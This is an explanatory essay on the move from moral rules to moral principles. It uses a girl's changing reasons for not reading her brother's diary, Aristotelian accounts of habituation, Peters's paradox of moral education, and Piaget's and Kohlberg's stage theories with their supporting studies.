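# From following moral rules to grasping moral principles: the grades of moral development and whether the move between them can be specified

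## What are the grades, and what would it mean to specify the move between them?

Moral development is the change over a person's life in how they tell right from wrong and why they act on the difference. Accounts of it often describe a series of ascending grades. Small children behave well because adults watch, reward and punish them. Older children follow many of the same rules when nobody is watching. Later, some people grasp what the rules are for, and can then deal with cases that the rules leave out or get wrong.

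The grades of moral development are easier to describe than the move between them. In the 1970s R. S. Peters, a British philosopher of education, asked how children can "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". His puzzle is now called "the paradox of moral education", although Harðarson (2021) points out in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke’s Second Perfection* that it is not a paradox in the logical sense. Nobody doubts that some people move from habit and tradition to reason, but it is hard to explain how they do it.

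### The diary

A girl's parents teach her not to read her brother's diary. At six she leaves it alone because they would scold her. At ten she leaves it alone even when the house is empty, and if asked why, she says that one doesn't read diaries. At fifteen she says that people have a claim over what they disclose and to whom, and that reading the diary would take that choice away from her brother. Her reasons have changed over these nine years, but someone who observed only her behavior would have seen no development.

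Her three ages stand for three grades. An enforced habit is right conduct maintained by reward, punishment or supervision. An internalised rule is one that a person took over from others and now follows unsupervised and treats as binding, whether or not she knows its point. In principled judgement, a person decides using her grasp of what makes actions right or wrong, and can extend, limit or override a rule accordingly.

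At the lowest grade of moral development, punishment may be most of what a child means by "bad", as well as a reason to obey. In his 1971 lecture *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg recalls asking his son, then in second grade, who the bad boys were. His son answered that they were the ones who didn't put their books back "and get yelled at".

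Suppose a friend leaves her phone unlocked on the kitchen table, with her messages open. Nobody has ever scolded the six-year-old over a phone, so if the room is empty, nothing stops her from reading them. The ten-year-old's rule is about diaries, so it doesn't settle whether she may read the messages. She may read them without guilt, or feel uneasy because a phone is somewhat like a diary. The fifteen-year-old needs no new instruction, because she understands that her friend wrote the messages only for certain people.

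One could fairly object that the ten-year-old merely learned too narrow a rule. If her parents had taught her not to read other people's private things, she would have left the phone alone with no more insight. For any one new case, there is a wider rule that would have covered it, so good conduct in that case cannot by itself show that a person has gone beyond rules.

A different case also tests the wider rule. Suppose a folded note falls out of the diary, and the girl fears, from what she has overheard, that it describes a plan that could get someone killed. Both the narrow rule and the wide one forbid her to open it. At six she wonders what her parents would do if they found out. At ten she leaves the note shut, or opens it and feels guilty without being able to say why opening it was defensible. At fifteen she can ask what her brother's claim protects, how it weighs against a life, and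 whether asking him would be enough. Her principle may or may not allow her to read the note, because two people who grasp the principle equally well can disagree about how strong the signs of danger have to be.

Her parents could amend the rule to forbid reading private things unless a life is at stake. Then someone will think of a case where the danger is to a person's savings, or where the signs of danger are weak, and the rule will need another clause. Morality is codifiable if this process could end in a finite set of rules that states morality in full and that a person could apply without further moral judgement.

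### Rules and principles

A principle is the general consideration that explains why a rule holds and where it stops holding. The corresponding knowledge is moral understanding, which means knowing why something is right or wrong, and not only that it is.

Philosophers use the word "principle" in more than one sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why actions are right or wrong, from guides, which people can use when they decide what to do, and notes that some principles are meant to be both. In its stock market example, "buy low and sell high" explains what counts as success but is nearly useless for choosing shares, while "have a diversified portfolio" explains much less but is much more helpful. The girl's rule about diaries is a guide. Her brother's claim over what he discloses is a standard,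 and by fifteen she uses it as a guide too. Using the standard this way takes judgement, but it can still be called a principle because, as the entry remarks, a principle can guide action without being an algorithm.

Kohlberg draws a sharper line, holding that only rules have exceptions. It is all right to steal to save a life, so "do not steal" is only a rule. The principle of justice justifies the exception, because it puts one man's right to life before another man's right to property. For him, a principle is a reason for acting as well as a rule of action. On this view, if the girl rightly opens the note, she makes an exception to a rule by following a principle that ranks life above privacy. One could equally say that she holds two principles, one about disclosure and one about protecting life, and that here the second outweighs the first. Both descriptions fit what she does. They differ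 over whether there is a single highest principle, which the idea of a grade does not require.

### Who has drawn such ladders

Plato's prisoner climbs out of a cave towards knowledge of the good, and Aristotle's learner becomes just by repeatedly doing just acts, a training of character called habituation. Wren (2014), in *Philosophical Moorings*, follows the tradition from these two through Kant and John Dewey to the psychologists Jean Piaget and Kohlberg; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* adds the Confucians, Rousseau and John Rawls. Piaget described two stages. As Crain (1985) summarises them in *Theories of Development*, children under ten or eleven think rules are fixed and handed down by adults or by God, while older children think people may change them. According to MoralEdK12's *Moral Development and Education*, Kohlberg found the process longer and more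 gradual, and divided it into six stages. A stage is an organised way of reasoning that, its proponents claim, follows others in a fixed order. "Grade" is a more cautious word, since it can mean either a distinct stage or only a region of a continuum.

Each of these accounts also ranks its grades. Wren observes that development, in the everyday sense, is movement from a less desirable state to a better one, so anyone who places principled judgement at the top needs a reason for doing so. The cases of the phone and the note supply part of that reason, because a person with only a rule has no answer to the first and may have a bad answer to the second. But being able to argue one's way past a rule is not progress in itself. Kohlberg quotes a junior high school teacher who repeatedly discussed cheating with her class and lost every time, because the pupils always found arguments that it was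 all right. A ten-year-old who stolidly keeps her rule does better than those pupils.

### Motive, grasp and reach

Between the ages of six and fifteen, three things change in the girl: her motive for leaving the diary shut, what she grasps (particular cases, a rule, or a principle), and how far her conduct extends beyond the cases her parents taught. These need not change together, but in an ordinary upbringing they tend to, which is why it seems natural to place the grades on a single scale.

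The traditional terms for a difference in motive are heteronomy, taking moral authority to lie in others' commands, and autonomy, taking it to lie in reasons one accepts oneself. Kant, who gave these words their place in ethics, used "heteronomy" more broadly. As Wren explains, Kant thought a person was heteronomous whenever something other than her own rational will ruled her action, including her own desires. He thought "Don't steal if you want to avoid problems with the police" was not part of morality, because it gives a reason only to people who want to avoid the police.

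A child can obey without supervision and still not be autonomous in either sense. A boy in Kohlberg's long-running study, whom he calls Richard, said at sixteen that mercy killing was wrong because God had put life into everybody. Richard was evidently sincere, and no one was enforcing anything. But he still based the value of life on God's authority, and Kohlberg comments that if God had told Richard to murder, presumably he would have done so. The ten-year-old with her diary polices herself, but she too may be enforcing somebody else's command.

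A person can also grasp a principle without being moved to act by it. A clever girl may explain exactly why diaries are private and leave her brother's alone only because he would notice. Kohlberg reports that researchers gave a hundred sixth-graders a chance to cheat and interviewed them about moral problems. Of the children whose reasoning fell below the principled level, 75 per cent cheated, against 20 per cent of those at that level. Among college students the figures were 42 and 11 per cent. So grasp and conduct go together to a fair degree, but some of those who reasoned from principle still cheated. Most of the hundred sixth-graders were below the principled level, so the 20 per cent may rest on rather few children.

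Reach is easy to misread. Generalisation means applying what someone learned to cases unlike those she learned from, so an observer can recognise it only if he knows which cases those were. Parents who drill separate rules for diaries, letters, phones and desk drawers will raise a girl who behaves well in many situations, but only because she was taught a rule for each. A timid child may really generalise, but from fear. After one bad scolding she touches nothing that isn't hers, so she leaves the note shut as well. A girl may also hold the right principle about disclosure and still pick up her friend's phone without realising that the principle applies. Wren, following the philosopher Nancy Sherman's reading of Aristotle, treats the ability to pick out what matters in a situation as a distinct skill that people can learn.

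Because motive, grasp and reach can vary separately, people at very different grades can act the same way. Kohlberg gives an example from Berkeley, where students had to decide whether to join a sit-in over political free speech, and researchers interviewed more than two hundred of them about moral problems. Of the students at the highest of his stages, 80 per cent sat in, compared with 10 per cent of those who reasoned from convention and the law and about 60 per cent of those who reasoned from their own advantage. By Kohlberg's account, this last group had mostly been conventional in high school, had rejected convention at college, and could not yet tell a morality of justice from egoism.

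### Four things "specify" can mean

Specifying the move from rules to principles could mean providing any of four things: a definition of the move, a test that distinguishes people who have made it from those who have not, the mechanism within a person that produces it, or a recipe that a parent or teacher can use to bring it about. Providing one does not automatically provide the others.

Kohlberg defines his top level by an effort to find values and principles that hold "apart from the authority of the groups or persons" who profess them. Even if he is right, a parent still does not know what to look for. When the fifteen-year-old says that people have a claim over what they disclose, she may have understood the principle, or she may have picked up the sentence from her mother, just as she once picked up "one doesn't read diaries". Kohlberg himself complains that parents who hear a few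 adult clichés from a well-behaved child conclude that the child has taken over their standards. Watching what she does will not settle the question either, because a finite set of examples fits more than one rule, a problem called underdetermination. Her record with diaries, letters and phones fits a principle, but it also fits several rules of different scope.

A test can detect something even when nobody knows what that thing is. People could recognise a fever by touch long before they knew what a fever was. Psychologists have two main instruments for measuring moral judgement, Kohlberg's interview and the simpler Defining Issues Test, developed by James Rest and his colleagues. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, much of the research now uses the Defining Issues Test. Even if both instruments sorted people without error, the results would not show what the people in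 the upper group had acquired.

The tradition is weakest on mechanisms. Wren writes that Kohlberg's and Piaget's stages are well known but that it is not always clear what drives a child from one to the next, and that Kant doesn't help, since he apparently assumed that a clear-thinking person of any age would want to think autonomously. Harðarson similarly complains that Aristotle did not explain in detail how habituation can lead to autonomy. Even if someone did find the mechanism, parents might gain little from it. If the change comes from years of quarrels, friendships and real responsibilities, for example, a mother who knew this could hardly arrange them all for her daughter.

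Kohlberg tried the obvious method, telling a child the reason for a rule, on his six-year-old son, and it failed. The boy had said that people don't steal because they fear the police. Kohlberg explained that he and most people don't steal because they think it wrong and would not want others to take things from them. The boy replied that he just didn't see it; it was "sort of crazy not to steal if there were no police". Kohlberg and his colleagues had more success when they had pupils argue about moral dilemmas with classmates one stage further on, while the teacher supported and clarified the more advanced arguments. In four months 35 per cent of the pupils moved up a stage, against 5 per cent in control groups. This is a rough method for moving pupils up a stage, but it failed with most of them, and a rise of one stage from near the bottom still leaves a pupil far from principled judgement.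 Wren adds that Kohlberg decided late in his career that such discussions did far less for moral growth than making real decisions.

The four depend on one another in one direction. Showing that a recipe works requires a test to count the successes, and defending a test requires at least a rough definition of what it tests for. Kohlberg's 35 per cent was measured on his own scale of moral reasoning. If that scale measures how pupils talk about moral problems more than how they judge them, then the classes taught pupils a way of talking about those problems.

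## How can practising right actions lead to understanding why they are right?

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building and lyre-players by playing the lyre. He thinks they need practice because nobody is just by nature, and that practice can work because justice doesn't go against human nature either. A stone falls by nature, so throwing it into the air ten thousand times won't train it to rise. Practice can also go wrong, since playing the lyre produces bad lyre-players as well as good ones.

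Suppose a boy's parents make him share his sweets with his sister. After enough repetitions he will probably share them without a reminder. It is harder to see how the repetitions could teach him why sharing is fair.

### Aristotle's puzzle

In Book II, chapter 4, Aristotle raises an objection to his claim that people become just by doing just acts. If they do just acts, they seem to be just already, as people who follow the laws of grammar seem to be grammarians already. Most scholars take this as a puzzle about how anyone can begin, since it looks as if only a just person could do the acts a learner has to practise. Hampson (2021), in *Aristotle and the necessity of habituation*, thinks they misread the objection, which she takes to challenge the need for practice. On her reading, the objector assumes that being just is nothing more than doing just acts, so practice has nothing left to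 achieve, and Aristotle is defending the need for it. Her reading stays closer to his wording, in which the objector concludes that the learners are just already.

Aristotle's reply works against both versions, because it separates what a person does from how he does it. Someone can write a correct sentence by luck or because someone else told him what to write, but he is a grammarian only if he writes it from his own knowledge of grammar. Russell (2023) finds nothing mysterious in this, since people learn to write or play an instrument expertly by first doing it in a beginner's way.

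But Aristotle thinks that virtue demands more than a craft does. A well-made product is good whatever its maker was thinking, whereas a person acts justly only if he meets three conditions. He must have knowledge, he must choose the act and choose it for its own sake, and he must act from a firm and unchangeable character. Aristotle adds that knowledge counts for little in virtue, while the other two conditions count for everything and result from doing just acts often. He seems to have in mind people who study ethics instead of practising it. He compares them to patients who listen carefully to the doctor and then do nothing he orders.

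Curzer (2002), in *Aristotle's Painful Path to Virtue*, divides the three conditions into five components. A virtuous person can tell which acts are virtuous, understands why they are, wants to do them for their own sake, reliably does them, and reliably has the right feelings. Repetition easily explains the reliable action. On Curzer's reading, Aristotle thinks music trains the feelings and teaching supplies the understanding. That leaves the ability to recognise virtuous acts and the desire to do them for their own sake, and Curzer finds it mysterious how anyone acquires either. If he is right, practice never produces moral understanding by itself, and at most prepares a person to gain it with a teacher's help.

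### "The that" and "the because"

Near the start of the work, Aristotle similarly writes that only people with a good upbringing can follow lectures on what is noble and just, because "the fact is the starting-point", and someone who sees the fact plainly doesn't yet need the reason. Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, translates the two terms more literally as "the that" and "the because". A boy has "the that" if he knows that it is fair to share these sweets with his sister, and he has "the because", which is moral understanding, if he knows why.

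Burnyeat builds these remarks into a sequence. First somebody tells the boy that sharing is fair, and he takes it on trust. His parents also guide him to share on many occasions and in different circumstances. Burnyeat thinks the boy learns mostly about particular acts, because Aristotle did not believe that neat rules could capture justice. From these cases he forms a general attitude to sharing that is more flexible than any rule his parents could have given him.

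With practice he also comes to enjoy sharing, and Burnyeat thinks this pleasure is the main reason practice can lead to knowledge. The boy has to enjoy sharing as the fair thing to do, and not just enjoy the extra sweets his grandmother gives him for it. He has then found out for himself that fairness is worth caring about, and can say he has learned that sharing is just in a sense that a boy who only heard it from his parents cannot. Burnyeat's evidence includes Aristotle's remark that a person's pleasures and pains are a sign of his character: someone who abstains from bodily pleasures and is glad to abstain is temperate, while someone who resents it is self-indulgent.

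The last thing the boy learns is why the judgement is true. He has already made it his own, but he still lacks practical wisdom, Aristotle's name for the ability to work out what to do in varied circumstances, so strictly speaking he isn't yet virtuous. Burnyeat thinks Aristotle meant his lectures for listeners like the boy. They are supposed to supply "the because", or the explanation, which then corrects and completes the listener's view of particular cases.

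The step from enjoyment to conviction is the best explained. If learning to love an act for its fairness is the same as learning that its fairness makes it worth doing, no further step is needed between them. Burnyeat explains less well how repeated sharing turns into enjoyment of the right kind, saying only that it takes time and practice. The step from "the that" to "the because" is called teaching, but it is not clear what happens in the learner when the teaching works.

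Still, there is good reason to put the explanation last, because an argument that appeals to fairness only persuades people who already care about fairness. Kohlberg told his six-year-old son why stealing is wrong ("the because") before the boy had learned that it is wrong ("the that"), and the boy found the explanation crazy.

Burnyeat's learner also doesn't fit neatly into any of the three grades. Unlike the ten-year-old with her rule about diaries, another girl her age might hate the thought of anyone seeing what her brother wrote for himself, but be unable to say why it's wrong. She has more than an internalised rule and would probably leave her friend's phone alone too, but she would find it hard to judge the case of the folded note.

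### Learning through pain

Curzer doubts that pleasure can teach people to value right acts for their own sake, as Burnyeat's argument requires. People who are learning to be good mostly have the wrong feelings, so right acts will often be unpleasant for them. A greedy boy doesn't enjoy giving half his sweets away. Practice may make it less painful, but that doesn't make it pleasant. The argument may also be circular, since the boy can enjoy an act for its fairness only if he already values fairness for its own sake, which is what the enjoyment was supposed to teach him.

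Even good people do not always enjoy acting well. Curzer mentions parents who justly punish their own child, and people who listen politely to a bore. Brave defenders may fight well and still lose the city. Aristotle conceded, in discussing courage, that exercising a virtue is not always pleasant, except to the extent that it achieves its end.

Curzer proposes that pain drives learners' progress. Most people first behave well because they fear punishment. Some internalise the punishment and start to feel ashamed of doing wrong. They also start to want to act well for its own sake, though they are often mistaken about which acts are right. When somebody shows them that something they did was wrong, their shame helps them learn to recognise such acts. They now know what they should do but often fail to do it. Regret over these failures drives them to form better habits of action and, later,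 better habits of feeling. Finally, a teacher explains why the right acts are right.

This is a more believable picture of an ordinary childhood than one in which virtue is enjoyable. But Curzer's first step has the same weakness as Burnyeat's account of enjoyment. Curzer supposes that some children move from fearing a scolding to being ashamed of what they did, without showing how. A child can also draw different lessons from the same pain. A boy whose mother scolds him for keeping all the sweets may conclude that it was unfair, that his mother dislikes it, or that next time he should eat them before she finds out.

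### Whether the learner must already mean well

One way to avoid these leaps is to deny that the learner starts from nothing. Jimenez (2016) argues in *Aristotle on Becoming Virtuous by Doing Virtuous Actions* that proper habituation involves doing virtuous acts for the right motive, "for the sake of the noble", before one has a virtuous character. The noble is Aristotle's term for what is fine or admirable in an action. On this view, the boy sometimes shares at least partly because it is a fine thing to do. Unlike a just person, he does so only occasionally and with mixed motives.

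Jimenez develops the idea in a later book, *Aristotle on Shame and Learning to Be Good*, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses. She argues that just as a learner becomes a good lyre-player by playing well, as far as he can, a learner of justice must sometimes act well in the full sense, which includes acting from the right motive. He must therefore already have some love of the noble, because habituation could not explain how he acquired it from nothing. In her view, shame makes this slight love grow by making him attend to what his actions reveal about his character and receptive to other people's judgement.

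The reviewer objects that Aristotle doesn't seem to allow learners this head start, since he says that nature gives people only the capacity to acquire virtue. Aristotle also doesn't say that shame produces the love of the noble. People may have to love the noble before they can feel ashamed, and they may have learned to love it in some other way, such as through music. Shame also looks like a poor route to autonomy, because it depends on what others think. Jimenez answers that learners choose whose opinion to value, and that they care about the opinion of decent people. The reviewer replies that this is only one choice, and that someone who leaves all his other choices to the people he admires will not become very autonomous.

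A learner who acts from her own motives also faces a problem about what she believes about herself. Makin (2013), in *Aristotelian Habits*, gives the example of a new parent, who cannot learn to be a good parent merely by following a childcare book and at some point has to make her own decisions. For Aristotle, a decision comes from working out how to achieve something, and nobody can work out how to achieve what she knows she will not achieve. But a beginner who is honest with herself knows that she will not yet parent well. Makin's solution is that beginners are usually blind to their own inexperience, so they think they are already acting well and can really try to do so. If he is right, this blindness helps beginners to practise but hinders moral understanding, because a learner who thinks she already judges well has less reason to ask why her judgements are right.

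Hampson (2022), in *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle*, argues that the learner does not need good motives at the start. In her view, he can discover something about virtuous acts by doing them, and this discovery can change what motivates him. He has to act himself, because watching other people do the same things would not give him the same view of them. For example, a boy might begin sharing to please his mother and come to see from his own experience that his sister's delight matters more to him than his mother's praise.

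Hampson's answer avoids the circle in Burnyeat's account because the boy doesn't have to value fairness before he starts. It also doesn't require an inborn love of the noble. But the change she describes doesn't always happen. Plenty of people give to charity for years because others admire them for it, and never discover a better reason. Explaining moral development would require knowing what the boy noticed that these people missed.

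All four philosophers are arguing about what Aristotle thought, and a correct reading of Aristotle could still be wrong about how children develop. They are also arguing mainly about motive, and a person can want to be fair for its own sake without knowing what makes one division of the sweets fairer than another. Even a complete account of how the boy comes to love justice would not explain how he comes to understand it.

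### The continuity problem

Parents train a child's desires and feelings before the child can follow much of an argument, yet this training is supposed to produce a person who grasps reasons. The explanation is missing an account of how training that doesn't work through reasons can do this, which is often called a problem of continuity.

Aristotle softens the contrast by dividing the soul into more than two parts. Digestion and growth don't respond to reason at all. Desire can't reason, but it can respond to reason, as a child listens to his father. Otherwise, Aristotle points out, there would be no use in advising or reproaching anyone. So habituation trains desire, which can already respond to reasons, at least when they come from someone else.

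Vigani, in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*, concludes that the problem rests on a misreading. If habituation were mindless drill, it would need only enforcers, yet Aristotle says it needs teachers. He also expects it to continue into adult life, so it must go on alongside teaching. Vigani criticises Curzer for separating habituation and teaching too sharply. Curzer relies on Aristotle's comparison of good habits to soil prepared for seed, and points out that farmers finish preparing the ground before they sow.

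Vigani's test case is the habit of saying "please" and "thank you", which she chose because if any good habit is unreflective, this one should be. But a child needs her intelligence to learn even this habit. When a parent asks "What do you say?", the child has to notice whether she has just asked for something or received it. After a few years she can thank a stranger who holds a door open, a case her parents may never have mentioned. She has learned to see when thanks are due, but she may still not know why people should be grateful, which many polite adults could not explain.

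Jimenez (2019), in *Empeiria and Good Habits in Aristotle's Ethics*, offers a different account, in which good habits give people the right ends, and experience teaches them to recognise those ends in actual situations and find ways of achieving them. Aristotle's professional soldiers have the experience without the good habits, and his citizen soldiers have the habits without the experience. The boy, then, could be thoroughly committed to fairness and still not see that giving his sister half of the sweets is unfair to a cousin who has come to visit. He would need practice in sharing with cousins as well as with his sister. This account adds a second result of practice besides good motives, but it explains how he applies fairness better than how he comes to understand it.

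The more reasoning an account puts into habituation, the easier it is to see how habituation could lead to understanding, but the less the account explains, because the learner was using his reason all along. Curzer's version has the hardest final step, since his learner gets through every stage but the last on fear, shame and regret, and then has to be ready for an explanation. Burnyeat's final step is easier, because enjoying an act as fair is already a way of judging it. Jimenez's emphasis on a continuous motive helps least with understanding, so she needs experience as well. Hampson's idea has the form a solution needs, since a discovery is a gain in knowledge and her learner makes it by acting, but if he discovers that an act is worth doing, he has discovered "the that".

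### Peters's paradox

R. S. Peters gave the puzzle its modern form with his image of the palace of Reason. In a 1963 paper, reprinted as *Reason and Habit* (Peters, 1974), he worried that the habits young children need before they can follow reasons may prevent them from following reasons later. For example, a boy whose parents punish him for asking why he must share will learn to share without asking for reasons.

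Peters thought that children nonetheless have to start with habits. His answer depends on distinguishing the content of morality from its form. The content is a set of particular rules, many of which vary between cultures. The form, as Cuypers (2014) explains it, is a few higher-order principles about how to reason: be impartial, consider people's interests, and respect their freedom and their persons. A child has to learn some content first, because he can't examine rules or apply them for himself until he knows some. Since many adults never get beyond conventional morality, Peters wanted everyone to learn at least a few basic rules that could be justified in any society.

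Suppose the boy has been taught that he must share his sweets with his sister. Once he has learned to be impartial, he can ask whether the rule treats them both alike, and whether it still holds when she has hidden a bag of her own. Peters's distinction shows why habit and reason need not compete, since the boy gets the rule from habit and can use the principle of impartiality to test it. But Peters doesn't explain how the boy acquires the principle. By his own account, many people hold moral rules all their lives and never learn to examine them, so learning the rules is not enough. He reasonably regarded the rest of the puzzle as a matter for developmental psychology, but that leaves his answer incomplete.

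Part of the paradox also comes from describing Aristotle's learners in Kant's terms. If habit is heteronomy and reason is autonomy, parents who form a child's habits seem to be ruling him from outside, and he will have to free himself from them. Kant denied that a gradual reform of habits could make anyone morally good. Aristotle did not contrast habit with reason in this way. He wanted parents to give the child desires that would later agree with the child's own reason. That removes the conflict in principle, but some parents will still raise children who are afraid to ask questions.

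John Locke was more specific about which habits would help. As Harðarson reconstructs it, Locke thought that whatever makes us most uneasy at the moment usually determines what we do. A drunkard can see that drink is ruining him, yet his thirst still drives him to the tavern at the usual hour. But people can learn to pause before they act on a desire and think about the consequences, which may make them uneasy enough to do something else. Locke wanted children to practise this from an early age, at first by submitting to the reason of adults, with love of praise and fear of disgrace to help them. He didn't regard a child who acts from shame as fully virtuous, but he thought educators could later graft the true principles of morality onto that shame.

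Locke's answer deals with Peters's worry better than Peters does, because a habit of stopping to think can hardly interfere with thinking. Harðarson calls it one of the best attempts to solve the puzzle, but grants that some people who care about honour merely conform to the norms around them. Pausing helps only those who know enough to reason about the case. If all the boy knows about sharing is the rule, when he pauses he will just remember the rule. Locke recommended mathematics as the best way to train the mind to follow connections between ideas, but his theory cannot settle whether a boy who can follow a proof is any better at seeing what is unfair about a division of sweets.

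## What stages have been described, and in what order do they come?

Peters left the rest of his puzzle to developmental psychology, where the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had already proposed an answer. Piaget thought that children learn to be impartial mainly from other children, and that adults often slow this learning.

### Piaget's two moralities

For a book published in 1932, Piaget and his colleagues asked Swiss boys to teach them how to play marbles, then asked each boy to invent a new rule and say whether it would be fair. MoralEdK12 gives two of the answers. Ben, aged ten, rejected a new rule because he thought a fair rule was one already in the game. Vua, aged thirteen, thought a new rule was just as fair as the old one because it left the game equally difficult. Ben can only check whether he already knows a rule, like the ten-year-old who knows that one doesn't read diaries,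 whereas Vua can judge an unfamiliar rule because he has some idea of what the rules of a game are for.

Piaget also told children pairs of stories and asked which child was naughtier. In the best-known pair, a boy on his way to dinner pushes open a door and breaks fifteen cups that he couldn't have known were behind it. Another boy breaks one cup while reaching for jam he isn't supposed to have. Younger children tended to blame the boy who broke fifteen cups, and older children the boy who was after the jam. The stories differ greatly in damage but only modestly in motive, so the younger children may have noticed the motives even though they gave more weight to the damage.

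Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child*, calls the younger children's attitude moral realism. They treat a rule as something that exists by itself, and judge people by whether they broke it, whatever they intended. Piaget traces this attitude to two causes. First, children under seven or eight don't yet distinguish laws of nature from rules of conduct, and may think that the sun stays away at night because it has to obey. Second, adults give them commands whose reasons they can't understand, and a small child puts the rule of having a bath before bed on the same level as the laws that the sun and the moon follow.

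A child who loves and respects his parents feels bound by what they tell him. Piaget calls this respect unilateral because it runs only from child to parent. He thinks it produces a real sense of duty but can't take the child beyond heteronomy, however wise the parents are, because justice depends on free consent between equals. Even a just command, such as a mother telling her son to share fairly, teaches him that sharing is right because she commanded it.

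Two boys quarrelling over a marble usually have no such authority over each other. To keep playing, they have to find terms both will accept, which makes each consider how the game looks to the other. Piaget thinks mutual respect grows this way, and that autonomy appears when a child wants, without outside pressure, to treat others as he would wish to be treated.

Piaget noticed an intermediate phase between the two moralities, in which a child obeys the rule itself instead of the adult. The child now thinks that lying would be wrong even if nobody punished it, and applies the rule to cases of his own. This phase is the same as the internalised rule. Piaget calls it only half autonomous, since the rule still comes from outside.

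Children's ideas of fairness change in a similar order. Until seven or eight, they mostly call fair whatever an adult decides, although they already object when adults break their own rules. From about eight to eleven they insist on equal treatment. After that they begin to allow for circumstances, for instance by favouring younger players. Six-year-olds told Piaget that hitting back was naughty, though they did it themselves, while ten-year-olds thought it was basic justice. Some children then went further, such as a boy of ten who preferred forgiveness because there is no end to revenge.

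That boy seems to have learned a reason, "the because", from practice, which Aristotle's interpreters found hard to explain. He has been in enough fights to see where returning every blow leads, and he can apply that reason to quarrels he has never had. Piaget explains that children first practise reciprocity and later make an ideal of it. This describes the change well, but it doesn't explain why other ten-year-olds who had been in as many fights went on hitting back.

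Piaget's case against adult authority is also more of an argument than a finding. He observed that children of ten to twelve organise their games better than children of five to seven, and care more about equality and about not cheating each other. But vocabulary and memory also improve with age, so these changes can't show that cooperation causes the sense of justice. He conceded that an adult who treats a child as an equal has an enormous influence, and that younger children often defer to older ones. His theory therefore depends on whether the other person treats the child as an equal, whatever that person's age, and a gentle father might do this better than a child who bullies.

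### Kohlberg's six stages

Piaget did not think that his two moralities formed definite stages, but Kohlberg thought that his own six did. He worked them out from the answers that boys in Chicago, aged ten, thirteen and sixteen, gave to a series of moral dilemmas. In the most famous dilemma, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist has discovered a drug that might save her. He charges $2,000 for a dose, ten times what it costs him. Her husband, Heinz, can borrow only half the money, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest. Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. The interviewer asks whether Heinz should have done it, and why.

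Kohlberg sorted the reasons into three levels with two stages each. The reasons below follow the examples in Crain.

| Level | Stage | A reason about Heinz |
|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1. Punishment and obedience | He was wrong to steal, because you get punished for stealing. |
| Preconventional | 2. Exchange of favours | He should steal it, because his wife might do something for him one day. |
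| Conventional | 3. Being a good person | He was a good husband and meant well, and the druggist was greedy. |
| Conventional | 4. Law and social order | His motives were good, but there would be chaos if everyone broke the law for a good motive. |
| Postconventional | 5. Social contract and rights | His wife's right to live comes before property, though a judge should still uphold the law with a light sentence. |
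| Postconventional | 6. Universal principles | Even the druggist would put life first if he didn't know which of the three people he was going to be. |

A person's verdict on the theft doesn't determine their stage. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both condemn it because it is against the law, but only the adult can say what laws are for. A child at stage 1 may also approve of the theft because Heinz asked first and won't get into trouble. The interviewer therefore keeps asking for reasons, and trained scorers compare them with the sample reasons in a manual. Several scorers grade the same interviews independently, and Crain reports that their agreement was high. This agreement shows that people can apply the manual consistently, but not that the manual ranks the reasons correctly.

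Kohlberg thought that people construct each new stage when an argument exposes a weakness in the one they have. He denied that the stages unfold from a genetic plan or that adults teach them one by one. Crain imagines a man who says that everyone must obey the law because society depends on it. A woman points out that Nazi Germany was well organised. He can't fit her example into his view, so he has a motive to look for a better view, and may start to ask what makes a society worth preserving. Kohlberg also stressed role-taking, or seeing a situation from other people's points of view. People consider more of these viewpoints at each stage, from a single authority's at stage 1 to those of everyone affected at stage 6.

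His student Moshe Blatt tried to produce such conflicts in a Sunday school class. He told the pupils about a Mr Jones, who needed to get his injured son to hospital and took a stranger's car by force after the stranger refused to lend it. One boy blamed the stranger and thought the law could charge him with murder if the son died. A classmate answered that the stranger had broken no law. The boy accepted this but still felt that the stranger had done something wrong, though he couldn't say what. Blatt then told the class that the stranger had broken God's law. Crain remarks that Blatt might have done better to let the boy look for the distinction himself.

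In Blatt's first experiment, more than half of the pupils rose a full stage in twelve weekly discussions. Later attempts mostly produced gains of a third of a stage or less, though still more than in classes without discussions. In a study by Elliot Turiel, children who only listened to adults' moral judgements changed slightly. These results support the idea that argument helps, but they are weaker evidence that conflict causes the change, since discussion also exposes pupils to better arguments that they might simply adopt.

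Conflict can explain why someone gives up a view, but it doesn't explain as well which view he takes up next. The man in Crain's example could decide that morality is a matter of taste, or that Nazi Germany wasn't really orderly. Kohlberg answered that a higher stage keeps the insights of the lower one and solves problems that the lower one can't. A person at stage 4 still understands that Heinz meant well, but also asks what would follow if everyone acted on good motives. James Rest found some support for this when he gave adolescents arguments from different stages. They understood the lower-stage arguments but disliked them. They preferred the highest-stage argument they heard, even when they didn't fully understand it, though people can also prefer an argument because it sounds grand.

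### Whether the order holds

Kohlberg claimed in 1971 that people move through the stages in order, never skipping one or going back. Older children tend to give higher-stage reasons than younger ones, but this can't show that any particular child went through the stages in order. Showing that requires interviewing the same children repeatedly as they grow up.

In two early studies of this kind, some teenagers seemed to skip a stage and others to fall back. Kohlberg concluded that his scoring relied too much on what people said and too little on how they reasoned. He and his colleagues wrote a new manual, using the interviews of seven boys from the original sample. They then applied it to another 51 boys, whom they had interviewed at least three times, every three or four years, over two decades. Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published the results for all 58 boys as *A longitudinal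 study of moral judgment* (1983). Among the 51, Crain reports, nobody skipped a stage and about 6 per cent showed signs of falling back. Four other studies found much the same, although in two of them a larger share fell back, up to 15 per cent.

The finding that no one skipped a stage is more impressive because the interviews were so far apart. A boy who passed quickly through stage 3 between two interviews would have appeared to skip it. But the interviews would also have missed anyone who fell back and recovered within three years.

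Kohlberg could have adjusted the manual until the stages came out in the right order, so testing it on boys whose answers had not been used to write it was a good precaution. But part of the order may still follow from the definitions. If stage 4 means weighing good motives against the needs of society, a person can hardly reach it before he understands good motives, so steps of that kind would come in order in any sample. The step from stage 1 to stage 2 is a better test, because the idea of a fair exchange doesn't require a child to have identified right with obedience first.

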